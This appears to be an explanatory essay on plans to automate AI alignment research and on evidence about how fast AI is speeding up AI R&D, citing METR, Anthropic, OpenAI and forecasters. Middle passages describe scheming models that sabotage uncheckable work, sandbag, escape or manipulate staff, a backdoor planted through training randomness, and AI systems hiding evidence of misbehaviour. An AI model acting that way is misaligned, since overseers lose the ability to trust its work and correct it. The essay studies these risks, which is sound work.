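Several features of AI research make the plan more plausible than it would be in many other fields. Experiments leave behind code, data and trained models, so other people can rerun them. Carlsmith considers empirical alignment research unusually well placed in this respect. Researchers can change almost anything about a model and see the effect at the speed of a computer, often with less computing power than capability research requires. Questions about how to train a large model from scratch are an exception.

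Leike suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. A reader of his January post objected that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Having copies repeat the work would catch a lucky run but might miss an error in judgement they all share. Running the code is also risky if it might contain something harmful. In his 2022 post, Leike conceded that when reviewers can't safely run a program, writing a new one may be easier than finding a hidden flaw in the old one.

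AI also reduces the work of checking. The agent that designs 300 experiments can also write tests for someone else's experiments, and a company can move computing power from producing research to checking it much faster than it can hire reviewers. Leike's early evidence was an OpenAI experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50 per cent more flaws in a text. The task was not hard, and he acknowledged that the people might not have been very careful to begin with.

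Demand for easier ways to check AI's work should be strong, because companies that want AI to cure cancer or design products need to know whether the results are good. Much of what they learn could help with alignment too. Carlsmith worries that this help may come too late, because a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion may automate AI research long before it automates biology.

If checks fail or take too long, developers can slow down. Without this option the staged plan would lose most of its value, because testing whether a step is safe has little point if the company will take it anyway. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, so a leading company can stop at least for a while. Carlsmith doubts that the world would manage a very long pause, which is one of his main reasons for wanting to automate alignment research. He still thinks extra time would be extremely valuable,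 because rushing the research during an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous even with a trustworthy automated researcher. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks a great deal depends on effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports his view that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent.

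### How Carlsmith thinks the plan can fail

Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but that there are many ways to fail. The research may be too hard to evaluate even if no model is trying to sabotage it. Models may play to their reviewers' biases or cheat on the tests, or reviewers may have no idea how to judge the work. He isn't sure how far scalable oversight can extend people's judgement. He suggests that a large team of average crowd workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, however carefully someone divided up the task and however many AI debates they listened to. String theorists might be just as unable to evaluate superhuman string theory.

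The plan could also fail because of more mundane shortages. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on. A company might never do the tedious work of adapting its agents to the job, or might build an excellent automated researcher and then give it too little time or computing power. Carlsmith also allows that no amount of research at the level of top human experts might be enough. In that case he would consider not building superintelligence at all, or enhancing human researchers, perhaps by emulating their brains on computers.

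He treats models that deliberately mislead people as a separate problem, because they undermine so much of the evidence. A scheming model could behave well in every test of how it generalises and then sabotage the work nobody can check. Leike's 2022 post gives an example of subtle sabotage. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in the finished model, and a reviewer who didn't know about this trick would miss it.

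A scheming model could also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. Even a perfect review of the research it hands in wouldn't reveal the better research it has kept back. Such a model might also try to escape or manipulate the staff. Carlsmith notes that science's good record of judging research has seldom had to withstand this kind of sabotage.

He sees three ways that alignment research could proceed despite the risk of scheming. The first models capable of top-level alignment research may not be schemers, especially if they resemble the models of 2025, which he thought were very unlikely to be scheming. If they would scheme by default, researchers may be able to detect or prevent it. Failing both, a company could use scheming models under tight control, for work that it can check very thoroughly. He finds this last option frightening and says a company should first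 look for another plan. Any such use should be temporary and should aim to produce enough good research to rule out scheming in the models' successors. Empirical work would be safer, because the company couldn't count on process evidence and would have to judge the output alone.

His confidence about the models of 2025 should carry less weight now that, as METR warned, AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. These cover-ups don't prove scheming, because a model can hide evidence to avoid a penalty without any long-term aim. But they make tests of behaviour less reliable, and the staged handover relies on those tests more at every step.

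### How fast checking has to improve

Checking can keep up only if it improves at least as fast as the work being checked. Take the 300 difficult results a day that required 1,500 experts because each result took one expert a working week to check. Suppose the number of results doubles every seven months, while AI tools halve the time each check takes every 14 months. After 28 months, there are 16 times as many results and each check takes a quarter as long, so the company needs 6,000 experts. If the tools halved the time every seven months instead, 1,500 experts would still be enough.

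Reviewers need more than speed, because decisions with higher stakes require more confidence. If a missed flaw would do ten times as much damage in the next model, reviewers have to let through a tenth as many flaws to keep the expected damage the same. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) similarly argues that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The post presents this as an intuition rather than a measurement.

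Improvement on average won't be enough either, because the handover can safely go only as far as the company can check what a model is aiming at, however good it gets at checking whether a method cuts costs. To find out whether it was keeping up, the company could plant flaws of each kind in the research of every new generation of agents and record how many its reviewers caught and how long they took. If catch rates held steady or rose as the work got harder, that would be good evidence for Leike and Carlsmith's view, at least for the kinds of flaw somebody had thought to plant.

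## The case that superhuman AI research is further off

Sceptics think superhuman AI research is further off than Christiano, Leike or Carlsmith assume, for two independent reasons. AI systems may lack the judgement that research requires. Even if they acquire it, they may make slow progress, because experiments need computing power, improvements get harder to find and people have to do some of the work by hand.

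### Good at the task, bad at choosing it

Sceptics accept that AI systems are good at well-specified engineering, but think they are bad at the harder decisions that research requires. An agent asked to make a training script run faster can measure whether it has succeeded. A researcher also has to decide whether the script is worth speeding up, when to give up on an approach that keeps nearly working, and what evidence would convince a colleague who doubts the result.

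In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that AI progress had kept pace with the exponential growth in AI papers, because researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas and neglect unfashionable ones. For decades the field sidelined neural networks, the basis of today's systems. Agents that run experiments quickly but choose them no better than people do might only speed up work on ideas that are already popular.

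Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and don't acquire a working model of the world. In research, that could mean an agent that describes an experiment well but predicts its outcome poorly. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Gary Marcus (2025) likewise argues that language models' recurring technical problems are inherent to the technology. He adds that productivity studies sometimes found gains of 30 per cent but never came close to the tenfold gains enthusiasts had promised.

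Marcus wrote that in November 2025. A year later, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from interviews and informal polls, and such self-assessments can be wrong. Marcus had already cited a study in which programmers expected AI to help them but got slower. Even so, Marcus's productivity figures are out of date because they describe much weaker tools.

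In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam makes a more specific case from the companies' own data. OpenAI found that its models, working without human help, finished 86 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their time horizon at 80 per cent success was roughly 15 minutes, compared with three hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's benchmark. The July figure was no higher than the figure for the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. Naam also points to a chart of Anthropic's research showing that AI systems collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of tasks but completed none autonomously.

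A research project strings many such tasks together. An agent that finishes each task without help 86 per cent of the time would get through ten in a row only about 22 per cent of the time, unless it noticed and fixed its own mistakes. But Naam acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks and METR's aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's researchers may also have stepped in even when the agent could have finished alone, because they had changed their minds about what they wanted or because a hint was quicker than waiting.

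METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and that each 1 per cent gain took people roughly 16 hours, though this estimate is very uncertain. Most of that time went on ideas that failed, so knowing when to drop an idea would have saved much of it. METR gave six AI models a version that people had already optimised heavily and a budget of up to $10,000, and the models made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones.

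Some evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of AI and human research decisions from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude models released in 2025 beat the human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and making a good decision within a project is a narrower achievement than choosing the right project.

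AI systems may also be able to do research without much judgement. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who shares Christiano's view that AI research resembles mathematics and thinks persistence turns up plenty of easy discoveries in both. Persistence works when attempts take few resources and failures are easy to recognise. A system can test a thousand bad guesses about how to speed up a script, but no company could afford to test that many about how to train its flagship model.

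People can supply the judgement in the meantime. A few researchers could choose the questions while agents did nearly everything else. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. The ability argument is therefore a good reason to expect superhuman research later, but it gives little reason to think AI research will stay slow.

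### Waiting for the same chips

Even if AI systems acquired good judgement, thousands of them would have to share the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. More ideas would mean longer waits for chips, unless the systems were good enough to need fewer experiments.

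Some ideas also need a large model to show their value. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for pretraining, the first stage of training, improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If better algorithms help mainly in bigger models, a company may have to build more data centres before it can benefit from them. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models simply because they were building ever larger ones. With fewer new chips, they might look for algorithms that don't need large models.

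Improvements can also run out. If the low-level code that runs a model's calculations is 50 per cent efficient, no agent can make it more than twice as efficient. And when AI improves only part of a process, the rest soon accounts for most of the cost. If training has two necessary parts that each cost $50 million, an agent that makes one of them a hundred times cheaper only cuts the total from $100 million to $50.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress is fast where AI helps most and then stalls until AI can help with the rest.

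The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find diminishing returns in research spending too. According to Noahpinion, they show that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has cost more than the last.

Running more agents may not overcome this. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that agents working in parallel solve many problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on hard problems often shrink very quickly and may stop. He admits that there are fewer such experiments than he would like, and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the result.

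The work that people still have to do themselves can limit how much AI speeds up research. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and she has to do the other half herself, instant coding can only double her output. Kwa applies this reasoning to the code that Anthropic's contributors merge, which has risen eightfold. If their other work had taken half their time and been a strict bottleneck, the amount of code could at most have doubled, so either that work sped up too or each result now takes more code than it used to. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

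The evidence on computing power is no clearer. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments, but their results were inconclusive. OpenAI evidently thinks AI labour justifies using many chips. It reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

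### Faster progress without an explosion

Whether these limits would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on how strongly each improvement in AI helps to produce the next. Suppose that new staff and chips alone would raise a company's models by 10 points a year on a capabilities index, and that each point gained in one year helps researchers gain an extra half point the next. The company gains 10 points in the first year, 15 in the second, 17.5 in the third and 18.75 in the fourth. The yearly gain approaches 20, so AI at most doubles the pace of progress. If the company then stopped adding staff and chips, the yearly gain would drop to about 10, then 5, then 2.5.

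If each point instead adds 1.1 points the next year, the gains are 10, 21, 33.1 and 46.4 points, and they would keep growing even if the company never hired another person or bought another chip. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Anyone who looked only at the first two years would see progress speeding up in both cases.

Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

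return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return 1.

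Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. They define capability as the exponential of a model's score on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, and use 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

Nobody has measured the remaining quantity, which is how much research effort increases with capability. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed about 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

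Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it would have to be.

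In the September model by Chan, Winter and colleagues, doubling the quality of AI software doubles research labour. On the 9 per cent estimate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about half. Both papers can be right, because one describes full automation and the other describes how far companies have got towards it.

The fourfold gain is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, it means Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff lost all AI help but worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking, which is very unlikely. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Research also depends on more than staff time.

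Other figures in the calculation may be too low. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency covers pretraining only, and Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho, published by Epoch AI, of a tenfold gain across all of training. Combining the published figures in their formula gives very different results:

| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Strength of the loop | Eventual pace of progress |
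|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 0.28 | 1.4 times the old pace |
| 4 times | 3 times | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 2 times | 10 times | 0.59 | 2.4 times |
| 4 times | 10 times | 1.18 | keeps accelerating |

(The last column assumes that staff and computing power keep growing as before.) One plausible change is enough to reverse the conclusion. Whitfill and Cunningham themselves call the calibration "very loose" in a July note published by METR (2026). They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also expect the loop to strengthen as models improve, and an average since early 2025 would hide that change.

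Naam is more pessimistic about the loop. He thinks it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a shortfall that large would mean AI had made research staff only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, which is near the low end of the range people report.

He also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's newer finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled contradicts him. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate hadn't changed, apart from a jump at Mythos, but METR also had scores for unreleased models.

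A doubled pace doesn't refute the rest of the sceptics' case, because a loop of strength 0.5 would eventually produce it. The gain from each new model would be more informative. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort really had doubled, and the newer model were less than 4.5 ECI points ahead of Mythos 5, then using Cunningham and colleagues' other values, the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself.

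METR also found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. This finding is the most direct reply to the argument about speed, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR has conceded that the redactions force readers to rely on its judgement more than they should have to. Chips, data or money could still run short later, even if METR is right about the next year.

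### What reviewers could do with more time

If the sceptics are right, the research lead will for some years still be able to follow most of what her agents produce. She could test reviewers on planted flaws over several generations of models and keep enough people in hands-on work to train the next reviewers. Slower progress would also give her more time to act on a bad result before the next model arrived.

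Even if superhuman AI research is further off, human reviewers would get no respite from the volume of work. If Naam is right about agents working in parallel, adding more agents will increase their output much faster than their ability. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could also overwhelm reviewers without ever becoming self-sustaining. At a strength of 0.8, where each speedup leads to another 0.8 times as large, progress would eventually settle at five times its old pace.

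The limits that hold back AI research would also hold back checking. A shortage of chips would restrict reruns of experiments. Agents that can't tell what evidence should convince a doubtful colleague would be poor reviewers of other agents' research, so people would have to do more of the checking themselves, at least until AI judgement improved.

The research lead can't learn from either argument how to find a harmful habit that a new training method has left in a model. With ten more years, she could try many more ways of looking for one. But a company that spent those years only on making its agents more capable would reach superhuman research with much the same checks it has now, and perhaps fewer people who could carry them out.

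## How close AI systems are to superhuman research, and when forecasters expect it

The sceptics' argument about ability has so far held up better than their argument about speed. METR studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly because of AI. But according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team found that AI systems couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by themselves to the most important parts of model training.

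METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held around 15 interviews and reviewed Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the team didn't try the unreleased models itself. It therefore relied on Anthropic's records and what the company's staff told it. Outsiders have to rely on METR because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

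### How METR calculated the speed-up

An acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. In Thomas's example, from *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, a company's score on a capabilities index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, so the factor is 2.

METR used Anthropic's index, the AECI. It dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so models that the company never released could go on the same timeline as released ones. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's graph in several ways, puts the newer trend at 29 points a year, which implies that the older one was about 15.

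Anthropic's published documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The newest three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the estimate of 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models. Changing the assumption about how benchmark task difficulty varies can also move the estimate to anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

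Such an assumption matters because an index has no natural unit. Suppose an old model solved 80 per cent of the tasks and a new one solves 90 per cent. The new model is only slightly better if the extra tasks are slightly harder than those the old model solved, but much better if they are far harder. The analyst has to decide how far apart to place the two models on the index.

The overall judgement of about 2 also draws on the interviews and on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The team is highly uncertain about this figure and wouldn't be surprised if the true one were 1.3 or 3. A new generation of models that used to take six months would take about four and a half months at a factor of 1.3 and two months at a factor of 3.

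### How much of it is due to AI

METR's team is confident that Anthropic's speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute (the computing power it uses to train models), which kept increasing at no more than its earlier pace. The other possible causes are harder to separate. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. One researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much AI contributed.

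The 80 per cent applies to the increase in pace. If the old pace was 100 and the new one is 200, AI is responsible for 80 of the extra 100, and without it the company would be moving at 120. AI therefore makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the acceleration factor is 1.3, and about 2.1 if it is 3. (It ignores whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025.)

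Because of this distinction, METR's figure doesn't strictly conflict with an older one from Anthropic, although it seems to. In its August 2026 risk report, as summarised by Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR compares the present pace with the past, whereas Anthropic compared it with what the pace would be now without AI. A company could have doubled its pace while getting only a 1.7-fold gain from AI.

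METR nevertheless thinks Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The private version had a central estimate just below 2, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

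Other estimates from before November were lower still. thezvi writes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Where these figures conflict with METR's, the newer assessment should count for more because it had more data, though Anthropic may soon revise it. Sam McCandlish said in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

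### Why the baseline matters

According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the factor of 2. If a more typical rate for that period was 20 points a year instead of 15, the same 29 points would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.45.

METR got a similar result, 1.4, when it included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's early progress may have been better than its figures suggest, which would make the 1.9 too high. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the combined figure weaker evidence about Anthropic.

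A switch to a new kind of model could also look like an acceleration of research. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence on three that progress had sped up. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of thought before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

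Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so METR's baseline combines about eleven months of slower progress with about eight months of faster progress. If Epoch AI's rates apply to Anthropic, the average over the baseline would be 1.4 to 1.8 times the slower rate, and the period after October 2025 would look 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as the baseline, even if nothing else had changed. This is a rough upper estimate, because the initial jump to reasoning models fell within the baseline and would have made it steeper, and because some of the later progress with reasoning models may be due to AI doing research.

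dprkay raises another possibility. The scores of the unreleased models tell against a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change in the trend, but dprkay finds that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one matches the data quite well. He also notes that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and takes them to be different versions of the same underlying models. If he is right, they provide less independent evidence than three new models would.

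A lasting speedup and a one-time jump can look the same after one year but lead to different results after two. Suppose a company's index rises by 29 points in a year, after previously rising by 15 points a year. If the faster rate continues, the index will gain 58 points over two years. If 14 of the 29 points came from a single jump and the old rate resumes, it will gain 44. The 14-point difference is almost a year of progress at the old rate.

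These objections don't eliminate the acceleration, since every estimate METR obtained was above 1, but they do weaken the inference that AI caused the doubling in speed. METR also relied on interviews to support that inference, and Brinsa reports that one researcher described a plausible way AI had helped. According to the researcher, coding up a single idea could take days, so some experiments never happened, but with AI's help researchers now test many more of their ideas.

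### Progress on tasks that have clear answers

METR's conclusion is about "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks where someone can define success in advance, such as making a program pass its tests or finding the answer to a mathematical problem. Developers can train models on these tasks by rewarding success, and an index can include them because graders can mark the results. The index therefore measures the kind of work that training improves most easily.

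The benchmark score could rise twice as fast while the research skills it doesn't measure improved more slowly. For example, an agent might become much better at running the 300 experiments for a new training method without getting better at noticing that they all test the wrong thing.

The bias may sometimes run the other way. METR also says that the AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects, in a list of limitations reproduced in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models score too near the top for further improvement to show. Some growth rates also seem to have risen again very recently, which is another possible source of error.

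Sales, like benchmarks, have a baseline problem as a test of AI's usefulness. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth could have accelerated as Anthropic's share of revenue rose, even if neither company's growth had sped up.

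### Why METR gave "12 times" little weight

In October, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain in productivity, but METR considered the figure very weak evidence. It came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and most had probably spent little time on their answers.

To answer reliably, each person would have to imagine the past month without AI. Some of the work wouldn't have happened at all. A researcher who tries 12 ideas instead of one may honestly say that she is 12 times as productive, but she would have picked the most promising idea first, and the other 11 may have been worth much less. In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR had already criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

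Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company as a whole could move only about twice as fast, which is METR's estimate. This would happen if AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the other 45 per cent, because all the work together would then take about half as long. The unaffected work might include waiting for training runs, agreeing on priorities and interpreting unexpected results.

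Anthropic's other publicised measure, an eightfold rise in code per engineer, has a similar weakness. The company said in *When AI builds itself* that the rise almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. Kwa found that the rise would still imply more than a twofold gain for researchers from coding agents alone, as long as the new code was as good and as compact as the old, but nobody outside the company can check whether it was.

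The suggestion that the feedback loop in AI research is already self-sustaining is also doubtful, because it is based on a rise from about 6 to about 12 in the same kind of weak poll.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

Anthropic has an index of how much of its AI research is automated. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic labels this level AL4, which means that Claude leads under human supervision. Naam noted from the company's chart that Claude completed none of the work autonomously.

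The 26 per cent is a share of work, so it doesn't mean that Claude made a quarter of the progress. A company would sensibly hand over the tasks that are easiest to specify, and a few decisions about the next flagship model may matter more than hundreds of those tasks. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. If a model gives too much credit to work that resembles its own, the index will be too high, and replacing the rater with a newer model could change the measured trend.

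On 6 September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

The AI "intern" still needs a good deal of help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The agents therefore finished fewer than half of these without help, and the share is lower still when failed tasks are included. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since its definition allows for human direction. But an intern that can do a task lasting several days may still need someone to check on it every few hours.

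The two companies could describe the same work differently. Suppose an agent plans and runs a day-long experiment, and the research lead corrects it once, for choosing the wrong model for comparison. Claude might have led this work by Anthropic's definition, while by OpenAI's it would be a success that needed human intervention. The correction might have taken her two minutes, or it might have saved the whole experiment.

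Both measures record how much an AI system does and how much supervision it receives, but not whether its work is better than the best researchers could produce. An agent could lead all of a company's research and still do it worse than people would, if it were cheap and fast enough to make up for the lower quality.

### Two research papers by AI agents

The most direct test so far is a pair of shadow evaluations, in which AI agents work on a question that human researchers have studied in work they haven't yet published. The agents can't look up the answer, and the original researchers can judge the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two such questions from unpublished NeurIPS work and allowed them six days.

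The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the agents could write and run code, the rejections were probably due to weaknesses in other research skills, such as designing experiments that answer the question and judging what the results show.

Two papers are a very small sample. Agents that could produce acceptable work a third of the time would still fail both times in 44 per cent of such tests. The judges had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them demanding. But they knew the subject unusually well, so they were better placed than an outside reviewer to spot a paper that only looked right.

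This result and METR's can both be true, mainly because METR measured what people and AI achieve together. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with three spent deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and seven spent building and running the experiments. If AI makes the building and running four times as fast, the project takes four and three-quarter weeks, so the pace slightly more than doubles. The AI system might still be unable to do any of the deciding or interpreting acceptably. If it did the whole project alone, it would then produce a lot of working code and a paper that its judges rejected.

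Kirgis and colleagues also tested public models, while METR's figure depends partly on unreleased ones that should be stronger, so some of the gap may already have closed. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that AI systems could soon make highly significant contributions alone. Two new shadow evaluations with the unreleased models would be more informative than another staff poll, and several dozen would be better still.

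Anthropic appears to have doubled its pace while people still provided much of the judgement. No published evidence shows an AI system doing the whole job of AI research better than the best human researchers.

### When forecasters expect it

Few forecasts directly address superhuman research ability. The closest is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI systems become better than the best people at AI research in the second half of 2027. It describes in detail one way events might go, so its date isn't a median forecast. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the same group, estimates that AI systems' time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months, which would make them six to eight times as long each year.

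Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028, in a 4 May 2026 post quoted by the financial news site Futunn. The Decoder reported that he meant an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement, and that he put the chance of this by 2027 at about 30 per cent. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a company may set a target that it expects to miss.

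In a post quoted by thezvi, Benjamin Todd extends the trend in Anthropic's automation data and finds Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps nearly automating it by the end of that year. Extrapolations like this depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Anthropic put the share of work led by Claude at under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. If the share rose in a straight line from 1 per cent, it would reach half by about February 2027 and 90 per cent by late 2027. If it followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same two points, it would reach half by October 2026 and 90 per cent by February 2027. Two points are too few to tell which curve is right, or whether the last tenth will take longer than all the rest.

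Other forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system".

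| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What it predicts | When, or how likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI systems better than the best people at AI research | Second half of 2027 (scenario) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Panellists mostly agree that AGI exists | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | An AI system builds its successor without people | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
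| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
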